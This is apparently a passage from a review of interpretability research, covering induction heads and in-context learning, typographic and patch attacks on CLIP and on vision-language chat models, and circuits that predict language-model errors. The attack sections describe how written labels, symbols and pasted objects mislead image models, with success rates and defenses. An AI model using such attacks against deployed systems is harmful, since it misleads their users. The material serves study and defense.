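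The Hapax model could still do few-shot learning. Şahin and colleagues gave both models five worked examples of each of 34 "abstractive" tasks, which call for a new answer instead of a copied one. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the Hapax model 19.5%. Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears in the examples by chance, and a model can benefit from copying it. Excluding those cases lowered the ordinary model's average to 15.1% and raised the Hapax model's to 22.1%. On the remaining prompts, the two models acquired the ability at about the same time. Function-vector heads also developed in the Hapax model and still mattered for its answers, which is evidence against the idea that strong induction heads must develop first.

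The lead of seven percentage points probably overstates the Hapax model's ability at the tasks. The mask removes the reward for copying, but it also rewards predicting something new, because after a second "Mrs" only continuations that have not followed "Mrs" before count toward the loss. Şahin and colleagues found that the model got worse at repeating natural text as training went on. A tendency to avoid repetition helps when the correct answer never appears in the examples and hurts when it does. On three sentence-level tasks, the Hapax model scored 9.4% with ordinary prompts, against 39.2% for the ordinary model, but 18.1% against 4.7% when the answer was absent from the examples. A fair comparison of the underlying ability lies somewhere between these two results.

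A stricter version of the experiment bears on the original hypothesis's loose matching because it also masked pairs of similar tokens, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss and reduced copying by 89%. With ordinary prompts, the resulting model did worse than the normally trained one on 17 of the 24 tasks where they differed significantly. When the examples excluded the answer, it did better on 16 of 26. The worse results with ordinary prompts could mean that approximate copying helps with few-shot tasks, but Şahin and colleagues caution that such heavy masking may also remove other useful training.

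Both models were weak at many of the tasks, and the main comparison used one training run per model. A model that can't rely on copying may also learn a method that an ordinary model would never use. The experiment therefore shows that abstractive few-shot learning can develop without many strong induction heads suddenly forming, but not which heads an ordinary model uses.

On the token-loss measure, by contrast, the ordinary model's score jumped early in training as usual, while the Hapax model's got worse. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only texts in which copying could not supply the 50th or the 500th token. The ordinary model's jump disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues had observed was thus largely an improvement in copying. An analyst could have found this without looking inside a model,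 because selecting the texts requires only their tokens, though the account of the circuit suggested which tokens to separate.

### Do stronger induction heads bring better few-shot learning?

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, strengthening them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen them by mixing short snippets into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. A typical snippet had twenty random tokens followed by the same twenty tokens. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse or used both orders. The snippets were common at first and tapered off to none. Models of the same size used the same amount of compute.

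In the two smaller model sizes, the snippets had the intended effect on induction heads, which appeared two or three layers earlier in the network and in slightly greater numbers. But few-shot performance hardly changed. On 14 standard benchmarks, the 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 23.9 with forward copies and 23.6 with natural text alone.

The result at one billion parameters is harder to use against the hypothesis. Sabry and Belz say the snippets reliably increase induction activity, but at this size the model trained only on natural text had earlier and higher peaks in that activity. It also did best on 19 short tasks, such as capitalizing a word or naming the next item in a series, so stronger induction heads went together with better few-shot performance. The snippets also replaced some natural text, and the models trained on them predicted ordinary text slightly worse, which could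 have lowered their task scores for a reason unrelated to induction heads.

Sabry and Belz then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, or an equal number of random heads. The table gives the percentage change in the average score on the 19 short tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Forward-copy snippets: induction heads removed | Forward-copy snippets: random heads removed |
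|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads hurt performance more in the models trained without snippets. Sabry and Belz suggest that training on snippets led several heads to do the same job, so each mattered less. A head's matching strength is a poor predictor of how much the model depends on it.

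These drops may not contradict Yin and Steinhardt, who found that removing induction heads from large models made little difference when they spared function-vector heads. Sabry and Belz did not spare those heads, and without that control Yin and Steinhardt also saw more damage than from random removal. The same caution applies to an earlier result by Crosbie and Shutova, which Sabry and Belz cite as a reduction of up to about 32% in few-shot gains on abstract pattern tasks. The 17% gain from removing random heads in the smallest model also suggests that the scores are noisy.

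### Where in the text each kind of head matters

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) later repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations on newly trained models in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They compared an ordinary three-billion-parameter model with a grown model, which starts with few layers and duplicates some of them during training, and a looped model, which passes the text through the same block of layers more than once. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

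In all three models, removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot performance more, and removing induction heads lowered the token-loss score more. A different research group has therefore found the same split between the two measures in a different family of models. Induction heads still contributed to few-shot performance, and more so in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one when many heads were removed. Part of the reason may be inheritance, since ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication.

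Kapl and colleagues also removed 9% of heads and plotted the added loss at each token position. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads initially did more harm than removing induction heads, but that harm leveled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position. In the grown and looped models, the harm from removing induction heads eventually became larger. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads remained more important even for late tokens.

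This last result seems to conflict with the token-loss score, on which induction heads mattered more in the ordinary model too. The conflict arises because the score subtracts the loss at a later token from the loss at an earlier one. If a model's loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the difference is 0.4. Removing one group of heads might add 0.5 at both positions, which leaves the difference at 0.4. Removing another group might add 0.1 at token 50 and 0.3 at token 500, which reduces the difference to 0.2 even though it raises the loss at token 500 by less. The score measures only help that increases between the two positions. A head that has identified the topic or task by token 50 and uses it equally well afterward contributes nothing to the score, even though it is using the context.

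### What the defenders can still claim

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure in-context learning differently. Olsson and colleagues explicitly defined it as falling loss, so low few-shot accuracy after a different ablation does not refute their claim as they stated it. On their measure, induction heads do matter more than function-vector heads in most of the models tested. That does not show that induction heads carry most in-context learning, and neither Yin and Steinhardt nor Kapl and colleagues report their share of the total. The filtered score from the Hapax study also suggests that much of the jump in the original measure comes from literal repetition, which makes the measure weak evidence about any broader ability.

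The best evidence for a broader role comes from tasks that require context but whose answers are already in the prompt. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences from a few random tokens that recur in different orders. The token "a" follows "c" in the chunk "b c a", but "b" follows it in "c b a". Attending to everything that once followed "c" is therefore not enough for a head to predict the next token, because the answer depends on which chunk "c" is in.

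Saanum and colleagues tested three models from the Qwen2.5 family. When they set the output of every induction head to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The three-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing an equal number of other heads had little effect. Some induction heads in later layers learned within the prompt to attend to the successor from the right kind of chunk. In the prompt about San Antonio and San Francisco, one such head attended more to "Antonio" when the sentence returned to the Alamo, while an earlier, simpler head attended to both cities about equally.

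These results support the premise that induction heads do more than match a single token, and show that some in-context learning depends almost entirely on them. They don't overturn the findings on few-shot tasks such as naming capitals, where the prompt contains no answer to retrieve. Saanum and colleagues removed all the induction heads, including any that might carry function vectors, so some of the damage could come from losing those vectors.

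The remaining dispute is partly about how much a mechanism can change and still count as induction. In *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer network to infer from four examples which of three labeling schemes applied, and then to label an item that was not among them. Accuracy plateaued at about 30–40% and then 75% before reaching 100%, and a different circuit formed at each of these three steps. In the final circuit, the first layer joined each item to its label, much as a previous-token head would. The second layer then attended to these pairs to identify the scheme, and the network supplied the answer from its weights.

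The first half of this circuit resembles the induction circuit, but the second half does not copy. If "a similar mechanism" includes this circuit, the majority hypothesis is easier to defend, but it no longer implies that removing the heads that copy random sequences will remove most in-context learning. The hypothesis still implies this if the circuit is excluded, and that prediction has so far failed for few-shot learning in large models.

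## Typographic attacks on CLIP and other images designed from neurons

Researchers can also use a mechanistic account to design an input that should make a model fail, as Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) did in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They found neurons in the image model CLIP that respond both to an object and to writing associated with it, and suspected that a written label could change how the model classified a picture.

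CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector. OpenAI trained the two together on images and text from the internet, so that an image and its own caption would receive similar vectors and mismatched pairs would not. The trained model can sort images into any classes that a user describes in words. To separate cats from dogs, the user encodes "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and matches each image to the description with the closer vector.

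### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

Goh and colleagues focused on a mid-sized CLIP model whose image encoder is a convolutional network, in which each neuron detects the same pattern at every position in the image. For neurons in the last convolutional layer, they examined the photographs that activated each one most, an artificial image optimized to activate it, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as pictures. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, and a picture of the word "spider". They called such neurons multimodal. They sampled 50 neurons from this layer in several CLIP models and judged 76% interpretable and 18% responsive to several unrelated things. They could not interpret the other 6%.

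To see how these neurons contribute to an answer, Goh and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the layer, using ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The score of each class is a weighted sum of neuron activations:

score of class c = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

The classifier was restricted to about three neurons per class, which made every weight easy to inspect. Even so, the correct class was among its top five predictions for 56.4% of images.

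### The finance neuron and the piggy bank

One neuron responds to pictures of piggy banks and also to a row of dollar signs. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a post that accompanied the article, calls it the finance neuron. The prediction that dollar signs on a photograph of a dog will make CLIP answer "piggy bank" depends on three premises:

1. The neuron responds to dollar signs even when they lie on top of a photograph of something else.
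2. Its activity raises the score of "piggy bank".
3. The increase is large enough to overtake the score of the pictured animal.

The word pictures support the first premise, but only for writing on a plain background. The classifier's weights support the second. Goh and colleagues also checked a similar link for words that name emotions. They ran CLIP on a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the neuron most relevant to an emotion, and confirmed that the matching word's score went up.

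The third premise is that the dollar signs raise the finance neuron's activation enough to change the answer. Suppose that on a photograph of a Chihuahua, "Chihuahua" scores 9 and "piggy bank" scores 2, and that the neuron has a weight of 2 for "piggy bank". If the dollar signs raise its activation by 4, "piggy bank" reaches 10 and becomes the answer. If they raise it by 3, "piggy bank" reaches only 8 and the answer is still "Chihuahua". The first two premises therefore imply that the "piggy bank" score will rise, but researchers have to measure how often the answer changes.

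Goh and colleagues first put wrong handwritten labels on several common items, including an apple. They report that this often changed the classification, but they give no rate. For a larger test, they wrote each attack text at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded if it changed the top answer from another class to the target class.

| Text added | Target class | How the researchers found the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
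|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | From a neuron | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Search of class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | From a neuron | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | From a neuron | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The prediction was right that the dollar signs would shift classifications toward "piggy bank". Covering 7% of a photograph might lower accuracy, but it would not by itself make the model classify more than a third of the pictures as "piggy bank". The third premise still failed for most images in this case, since the model did not classify the other 63.6% that way.

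These results don't establish that the finance neuron caused the errors. The attacked classifier was correct on 74.2% of the unaltered images, so it must have been stronger than the three-neuron version, and it could use other neurons that respond to dollar signs. The neuron behind the "trash" attack also responds to necklaces, so its activity alone may not determine which class the classifier chooses. A direct test would leave the text on the photograph and hold the neuron at the activation it had without the text. If the classifier then answered "dog" again, the neuron would be necessary for the error. Goh and colleagues report no such test. They also don't say how many texts suggested by neurons they tried and discarded.

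### What an outsider could have guessed

Someone might have expected this weakness without looking inside CLIP, because captions on the internet often repeat words visible in the picture, such as a brand or a book title. A model that learns to match captions to images therefore benefits from learning to read text in images, and a false label may then mislead it.

The project's history partly supports this objection. According to the contribution notes by Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read. He proposed the attacks after the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images. It is unclear from the notes whether that discovery came from neurons or from the model's answers. The prediction has no dated record, so it gets the middle grade for timing.

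Six of the nine attacks that Goh and colleagues list came from a brute-force search that needed only the model's outputs, with no information about its neurons. The search looked for short class names that were effective when written on an image, and it found "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library". For one photograph of a Chihuahua, writing "pizza" eight times changed the model's top answer from "Chihuahua" at 17.5% to "pizza" at 83.7%.

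The other three attacks came from studying neurons, and none uses the name of its target class as its text. A search of class names could not have found that dollar signs lead to "piggy bank". Studying the neurons therefore revealed specific pairs of texts and classes, though anyone who thought about the training data could have predicted the general weakness.

Even these pairs might have been found without examining neurons. A person asked for words that go with "waste container" would probably suggest "trash", and "meow" is an obvious guess for a cat. A researcher could also use CLIP's text encoder to rank thousands of words by how close their vectors are to that of the class name, then try the top few. Goh and colleagues did not compare their neuron-based choices with either method. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* later searched over graphical symbols and text that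 does not match the target class. Some of the symbols and texts it found reinforced each other enough for the attack to succeed every time, and attacks kept up to 90% of their effectiveness on other models.

### Baseballs, blue water and igloos

Two earlier studies produced fooling images that are harder to guess from the training data. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They recorded the network's activations at one random position in each of a million images, placed similar activations near each other on a map, and divided the map into cells. For each cell, they generated a picture of what the average activation represents and estimated which classes that activation supports.

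When they compared the activations that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark", they noticed that one of the shark activations looked like a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. This suggested that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale would push the model's answer toward "shark". They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the model's top answer became "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the top answer changed to "baseball".

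Carter and colleagues then tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each. The patches changed the model's answer to the intended class in about 40% of images, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They also tested each patch against a patch of random noise, to check that it did more than hide part of the picture. They write that the atlas revealed these patches before they knew to look for them, but caution that many comparisons suggested no patch and that some suggested patches had little or no effect.

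Someone who knew only that the network had learned from labeled photographs would have had little reason to try putting a baseball on a whale. Another example from Carter and colleagues was easier to guess. Adding noodles pushed the network's answer from "frying pan" toward "wok", and they suspect this is because the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks. They also concede that another method would probably work better for finding such patches systematically. A program could paste pictures of every class onto pictures of every other class and record the network's answers, although it would have to test a very large number of combinations.

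Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the visual map with written rules. Their network classified scenes, and they described each neuron in its last convolutional layer by a logical formula over labeled concepts, such as "water or river, and not blue". They then looked for neurons with a large weight for some class and an odd description, and edited photographs by hand to activate or silence them. (They fooled a language classifier in the same way, with single words.)

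A neuron for water that isn't blue contributed to the class "swimming hole". Coloring the water in one photograph blue changed the answer to "grotto" in many of the four networks tested. Another neuron contributed to "clean room" and also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room", but this did not work on the other networks.

How useful the neurons were for finding an error depends on whether the error transferred between networks. All four networks were trained on the same collection of scenes, and Mu and Andreas attribute the shared error about blue water to biases in that collection. An analyst could perhaps have found those biases by comparing the colors of water across classes. The igloo error is specific to one network, so an analyst could not have found it from the training data alone.

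These examples show that a neuron's description can lead to a correct prediction, but not how often. Mu and Andreas chose the photographs by hand and give no success rate over many images. When they varied the size and position of the pasted pictures, the igloo worked reliably unless it was too small, but a patch meant to make the model label a street as a fire escape worked less reliably. The descriptions also fit the neurons only loosely. With the longest formulas used in this analysis, the regions where a neuron was strongly active and the regions that fitted its formula overlapped on average in only about 10% of their combined area.

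### Handwritten labels and newer models

Goh and colleagues measured success rates with printed text on digital images. For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues photographed 1,162 scenes in which an object stands beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They made a second version of each photograph with the writing painted over, and a third with the same word in a printed font. The model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note.

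Handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. The accuracy of OpenAI's smallest convolutional CLIP, which is related to the one Goh and colleagues studied, fell from 97.8% to 36.6%. Guessing between the two options would yield 50%, so this model chose the handwritten label more often than the correct one. Printed words had a somewhat stronger effect. Among models that did well on the clean photographs, about 95% of the handwritten attacks that worked also worked in print, but many printed attacks failed in handwriting. The automated test by Goh and colleagues may therefore have overstated the effect of handwritten notes.

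One encoder design scored between 68.4% and 91.8% on the handwritten photographs, depending on which collection of images and captions it was trained on. These differences could support a sharper test of the neuron account. Goh and colleagues claim that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons. If so, researchers should be able to measure how strongly a new model's neurons respond to writing and forecast its accuracy on such photographs before testing it. That forecast would have to be more accurate than one based on the training data alone.

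Many chat models that accept images contain a CLIP-type encoder, which passes its output to a language model. Westerhoff and colleagues gave several of these chat models the same choice between two answers.

| Model | Accuracy with the writing hidden | Accuracy with the handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder used in LLaVA, on its own | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
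| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The three LLaVA models share one image encoder, yet the largest resisted the attack far better than the encoder on its own. An account of the encoder predicts the whole system's behavior only if no later part of the system separates what is written from what is pictured, and that assumption fails here. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models reduce the weakness, but the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 52.0%, below the 58.1% of the 4-billion version. The table describes systems from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released newer models.

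### Removing the heads that carry text

If particular components carry the written word to the output, ablating them should protect the model from typographic attacks. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues tested this in *Dyslexify* (2025) on five CLIP models whose image encoders are transformers. These encoders split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. An extra token, called the class token, collects information from the patches, and its final vector represents the whole image.

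Hufe and colleagues wrote a wrong label on each photograph in a large set from ImageNet and trained probes to read either the object or the label from the class token. Information about the object built up gradually from layer to layer, while information about the label was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. The researchers suspected that a few attention heads in those later layers copy information about the label from the image patches to the class token.

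To find these heads, Hufe and colleagues placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention from the class token to the patches went to that area. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest. They then went down the ranking and selected a head for ablation whenever ablating it improved accuracy on the mislabeled images. They stopped once accuracy on ordinary images had dropped by a percentage point, or after ten heads in a row brought no improvement. They selected at most 10.1% of a model's heads. The ablation sets only these heads' contribution to the class token to zero.

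They also ran the kind of causal test that Goh and colleagues had not run for the finance neuron. They kept the mislabeled image unchanged and adjusted how the selected heads divided their attention between the patches and the class token. As the account implies, increasing attention to the patches made the written label more probable, and reducing it weakened the attack.

The selection used mislabeled ImageNet photographs, so improvement on such images partly results from the fitting. Photographs with real handwriting are a better test. If the account is right, accuracy on them should rise while accuracy on ordinary images stays about the same, though Hufe and colleagues did not forecast by how much. On the largest handwritten set, RTA-100, the five models gained between 11.9 and 16.6 percentage points. On two smaller sets, the gains ranged from 9.4 to 31.1 points. Accuracy on ordinary images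 mostly stayed within a point of the original, and the largest drop was 1.7 points.

The gains were smaller on RTA-100 than on the mislabeled ImageNet images, where they ranged from 16.7 to 22.1 points. The ablated models also remained vulnerable, doing 6 to 14 points worse on ImageNet with the false label than without it. The text may cause some of this gap by hiding part of the object, but some of the written information probably still reaches the class token by other routes.

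Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui published in 2023, trains an extra token that goes into CLIP's text encoder, without locating any heads. When Hufe and colleagues compared it on one model with the defense that relies on locating heads, it did about as well.

| Handwritten set | No defense | Defense-Prefix | Heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Disentangling | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
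| PAINT | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |

Ablation did better on two of the sets and much worse on the third. Its practical advantage is that it requires no training by gradient descent.

The account of the heads also implies that the defense may not fully protect chat models such as LLaVA. Ablation stops the selected heads from writing to the class token, but the patch tokens still contain the text. These chat models use the patch tokens as well, so a false label could still reach the language model. Hufe and colleagues point out this risk and leave testing it to future work.

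## Wrong answers predicted from circuits in language models

A circuit can produce right answers by a shortcut, a rule that agrees with the correct one on most inputs but not all. Someone who knows the shortcut can predict which inputs the model will get wrong and what answer it will give. As with the invented circuit that copies the most recent bracket, the prediction holds only if the circuit still follows its shortcut on those inputs and no other part of the model corrects the result. Shortcut errors follow from the steps of a calculation, unlike CLIP's "piggy bank" error, which dollar signs triggered through an association between a neuron and a class.

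### Counting brackets in Python

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found a bracket circuit by training models that are easier to interpret. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to every entry, or channel, of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights after each training step and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many of them.

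All the models were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, and for each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in a dense model that predicted text equally well. They then chose three tasks that looked simple and worked out by hand how the circuit for each one operates, spending about a day per task.

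In one of these tasks, the model has to close a flat list with "]" and a nested list with "]]". The circuit does this in three steps:

1. **Detection.** The token "[" activates a few channels that together serve as an open-bracket detector.
2. **Averaging.** An attention head in layer 2 gives every token practically the same score, so each of the n tokens so far receives a weight of 1/n. The head therefore writes the average of the detector over the whole context into one channel, which Gao and colleagues call the list depth.
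3. **Thresholding.** A head in layer 4 compares the list depth with an attention sink, here a fixed quantity that competes with the tokens for attention. If the depth is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. If it is high enough, the head raises the score of "]]".

The shortcut is in the second step. The correct rule depends on how many brackets are open, but the circuit measures how densely open brackets occur in the text:

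list depth ≈ number of open brackets / number of tokens

Suppose the detector is 1 at every open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. These invented numbers show where the circuit should go wrong:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
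| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] | ] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | ]] |

Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of error on the complete model, not just the isolated circuit. A code comment with unmatched brackets led the model to close a flat list with "]]". When they made nested lists longer, the model began to close them with "]". They call this effect context dilution and write that it "correlates exactly" with the size of the list-depth channel. They plot the relationship but don't state an error rate. The paper presents both errors as consequences of the circuit but has no dated record of the predictions, so the predictions belong in the middle grade for timing.

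The agreement with the channel supports the account because the channel links the list's length to the answer. Intervening on the channel would give stronger evidence. If researchers held it at its short-list value while the model read a long list, the model should output "]]" again.

Context dilution also affected dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness is not peculiar to sparse training. But the dense models may not count brackets in the same way. The paper also shows that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points. Some shared errors are therefore likely even if their circuits differ, and any model might handle long nested lists badly if they are rare in the training code.

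Gao and colleagues don't compare their predictions with a black-box baseline. An outsider might well guess that a small model would make errors when a bracket opened many tokens earlier, or when a comment contains brackets. The averaging account makes two finer predictions, but the paper reports no test of either. The first is that forty tokens of bracket-free text before a nested list should do as much harm as forty extra tokens inside it, because the head gives every token the same weight. If the errors came only from distance to the opening bracket, text before the list would have no effect. The second is that extra brackets in a comment should repair the error on a long list. With the invented numbers, five of them would raise the average from 2/40 to 7/45, or about 0.16, and bring back the correct "]]".

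### The cost of a readable circuit

The method has so far worked only on small models. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. Current chips multiply large blocks of numbers efficiently, but most of those multiplications are wasted when nearly all the numbers are zero. Gao and colleagues had not scaled the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they consider it infeasible to train leading models this way or to use the method to explain them fully. They add that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

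Gao and colleagues simplified even the bracket circuit, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. They say they are "reasonably confident" in the result. Their circuits also do not meet a stricter standard of faithfulness, under which researchers should be able to swap any two activations that the explanation of the circuit treats as equivalent without changing the model's behavior.

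One possible workaround is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In a preliminary test, Gao and colleagues edited a channel in the sparse model that records whether a string opened with a single or a double quotation mark, then translated the edit into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line with a colon, also had the expected effect, but a weaker one. Gao and colleagues have not yet used bridges to forecast errors in a dense model.

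### Repeating one word many times

Dilution also explains why a language model asked to repeat one word over and over may eventually drift into unrelated text. Nasr and colleagues had already described this failure in 2023, so it was not a prediction. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced it to the way models treat the first token of a text.

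Language models often direct a large share of their attention to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. In LLaMA-2, the model that Yona and colleagues studied most closely, heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself because no token precedes it, and the resulting output marks it as the first. One or two neurons in an early MLP respond to this mark by adding very large values to the token's residual stream, which cause heads in later layers to attend to that token.

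A long run of one word imitates the mark. A head's output is a weighted average of what it reads from each token, and all copies of a word contribute the same vector v. If k other tokens come first, n copies follow, and the head weights all tokens equally, then

output = n/(n + k) · v + k/(n + k) · (average contribution of the other tokens)

If the context contains ten other tokens, those tokens supply half the head's output after ten copies of the word but only 1% after 990. The output approaches v, which the head would produce for the word alone at the start of a text. The first layer therefore marks the later copies as first tokens too, and they attract attention they should not receive. Yona and colleagues proved a general version of this convergence and observed it in LLaMA-2 within 500 repetitions.

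If this account is right, holding the responsible neuron at its normal level should let the model keep repeating the word. Yona and colleagues show examples where it does. This fix changed three models' scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points.

The more novel prediction concerns texts that don't repeat a word. In LLaMA-2, different first-layer heads handle different groups of words. Yona and colleagues reasoned that a sequence of different words from one group might cause the same error in that group's head as a repeated word does. In their examples, the residual streams of such words did become far larger than those of ordinary tokens. This confirms the first half of the prediction, which concerns the model's internals, but Yona and colleagues did not measure how often such sequences disrupt the output. They also did not compare their method with a search that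 uses only the model's outputs, which would be the natural baseline. However, someone without access to the internals would have little reason to guess which unrelated words belong together, because the grouping depends on the heads.

The account doesn't reliably predict when repetition will cause trouble. Some words never triggered the mechanism in LLaMA-2, and the number of repetitions required ranged from 450 to 4,000 across four models. The proof applies to any word, but only as the number of copies grows without limit, so it doesn't give the number of copies needed for a particular word. The first-layer behavior was specific to LLaMA-2, although the other models had similar neurons.

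### Carries in addition

When a language model adds numbers, the shortcut comes from the order in which it writes the digits. People add from right to left so that each carry is ready when they need it. A model normally writes the leftmost digit first, so each digit has to include any carry from columns the model hasn't written yet.

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers. From attention patterns and ablations, they concluded that it computes a typical answer digit from three columns. One head adds the two digits in the column itself. Another checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry, or sums to exactly 9 and so would pass on a carry from further right. A third checks whether the column after that produces a carry. The MLP then looks up the answer digit for each of the 10 × 3 ×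 2 = 60 combinations, though they did not confirm this last step by experiment.

The circuit can handle 45 + 55, where the tens sum to 9 and the units carry, so the hundreds digit correctly becomes 1. It should fail on 445 + 555, where the carry has to pass through two columns that sum to 9. The circuit computes the thousands digit from only the hundreds and tens, which both sum to 9 and produce no carry of their own. It misses the carry from the units, so the thousands digit comes out as 0. The other digits are also 0, so the algorithm that Quirke and Barez wrote down gives 0 instead of 1,000.

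Training loss followed this pattern and was low for sums like 45 + 55 but high for sums like 445 + 555. A second model, with a different random seed, optimizer and answer format, had the same weakness. Quirke and Barez support the claim with losses, not a count of wrong answers. One of their tables fits the claim poorly, since the final loss is below 0.001 for questions with a column summing to 9, compared with 0.021 for questions without carries. They caution that these figures are weak evidence because they had added questions of the rare type to the training data.

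It is also unclear whether the failure was predicted before it was observed. The paper's introduction says that analysis predicted the failure and experiments confirmed it, but the later sections report the failure from training graphs before they describe the circuit. Someone who knew only the training data could also have expected errors, because long chains of carries are rare in random sums. The circuit makes the prediction more specific: errors begin when a carry must cross two columns of 9 rather than one, and a particular digit will be wrong. Some transformers that add don't have this weakness. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes models that do pass a carry across several digits.

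Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed a similar shortcut for general-purpose language models and derived an error rate from it. They suggest that a model looks only one column ahead. When it adds 147 and 255, it sees that the tens sum to 9, can't tell whether a carry will arrive from the units, and guesses whether the answer begins with 3 or 4. A column of two digits can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and only a sum of 9 leaves the carry uncertain. Baeumel and colleagues therefore predict that the first digit will be right in

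(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 ≈ 97.4%

of cases. The measured accuracy was 97.1% for Gemma and 94.6% for Mistral, or 98.0% and 97.5% when the prompt included a worked example.

The prediction matches the measurements less closely than it appears to, because the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits sum to 9, so with random digits the uncertain case comes up about 10% of the time, and the predicted accuracy is about 95%. Three of the four measured values are two to three percentage points higher than that. The models may be right more than half the time in the uncertain case, or may sometimes look further ahead. The same correction lowers the predicted accuracy for sums of four numbers from 88% to 85%.

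Baeumel and colleagues found better support with a more specific test, which used five sets of 100 sums. Gemma and Mistral had trouble with the first digit in the two sets where the tens digits summed to 9, whether or not a carry arrived. Llama-3 writes three digits at a time, so the researchers tested it on six-digit numbers and predicted beforehand which digit would be less accurate. Accuracy on that digit dropped when the carry came from two columns away.

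The rule's predictions succeeded, but the evidence that it describes a mechanism is limited. Baeumel and colleagues relied on probes rather than tracing a circuit, and the probes could rarely recover the units digit from Gemma or Mistral while the model was writing the hundreds digit. A black-box method would probably have done as well, since an analyst could have found the same rule by sorting wrong answers according to their column sums.

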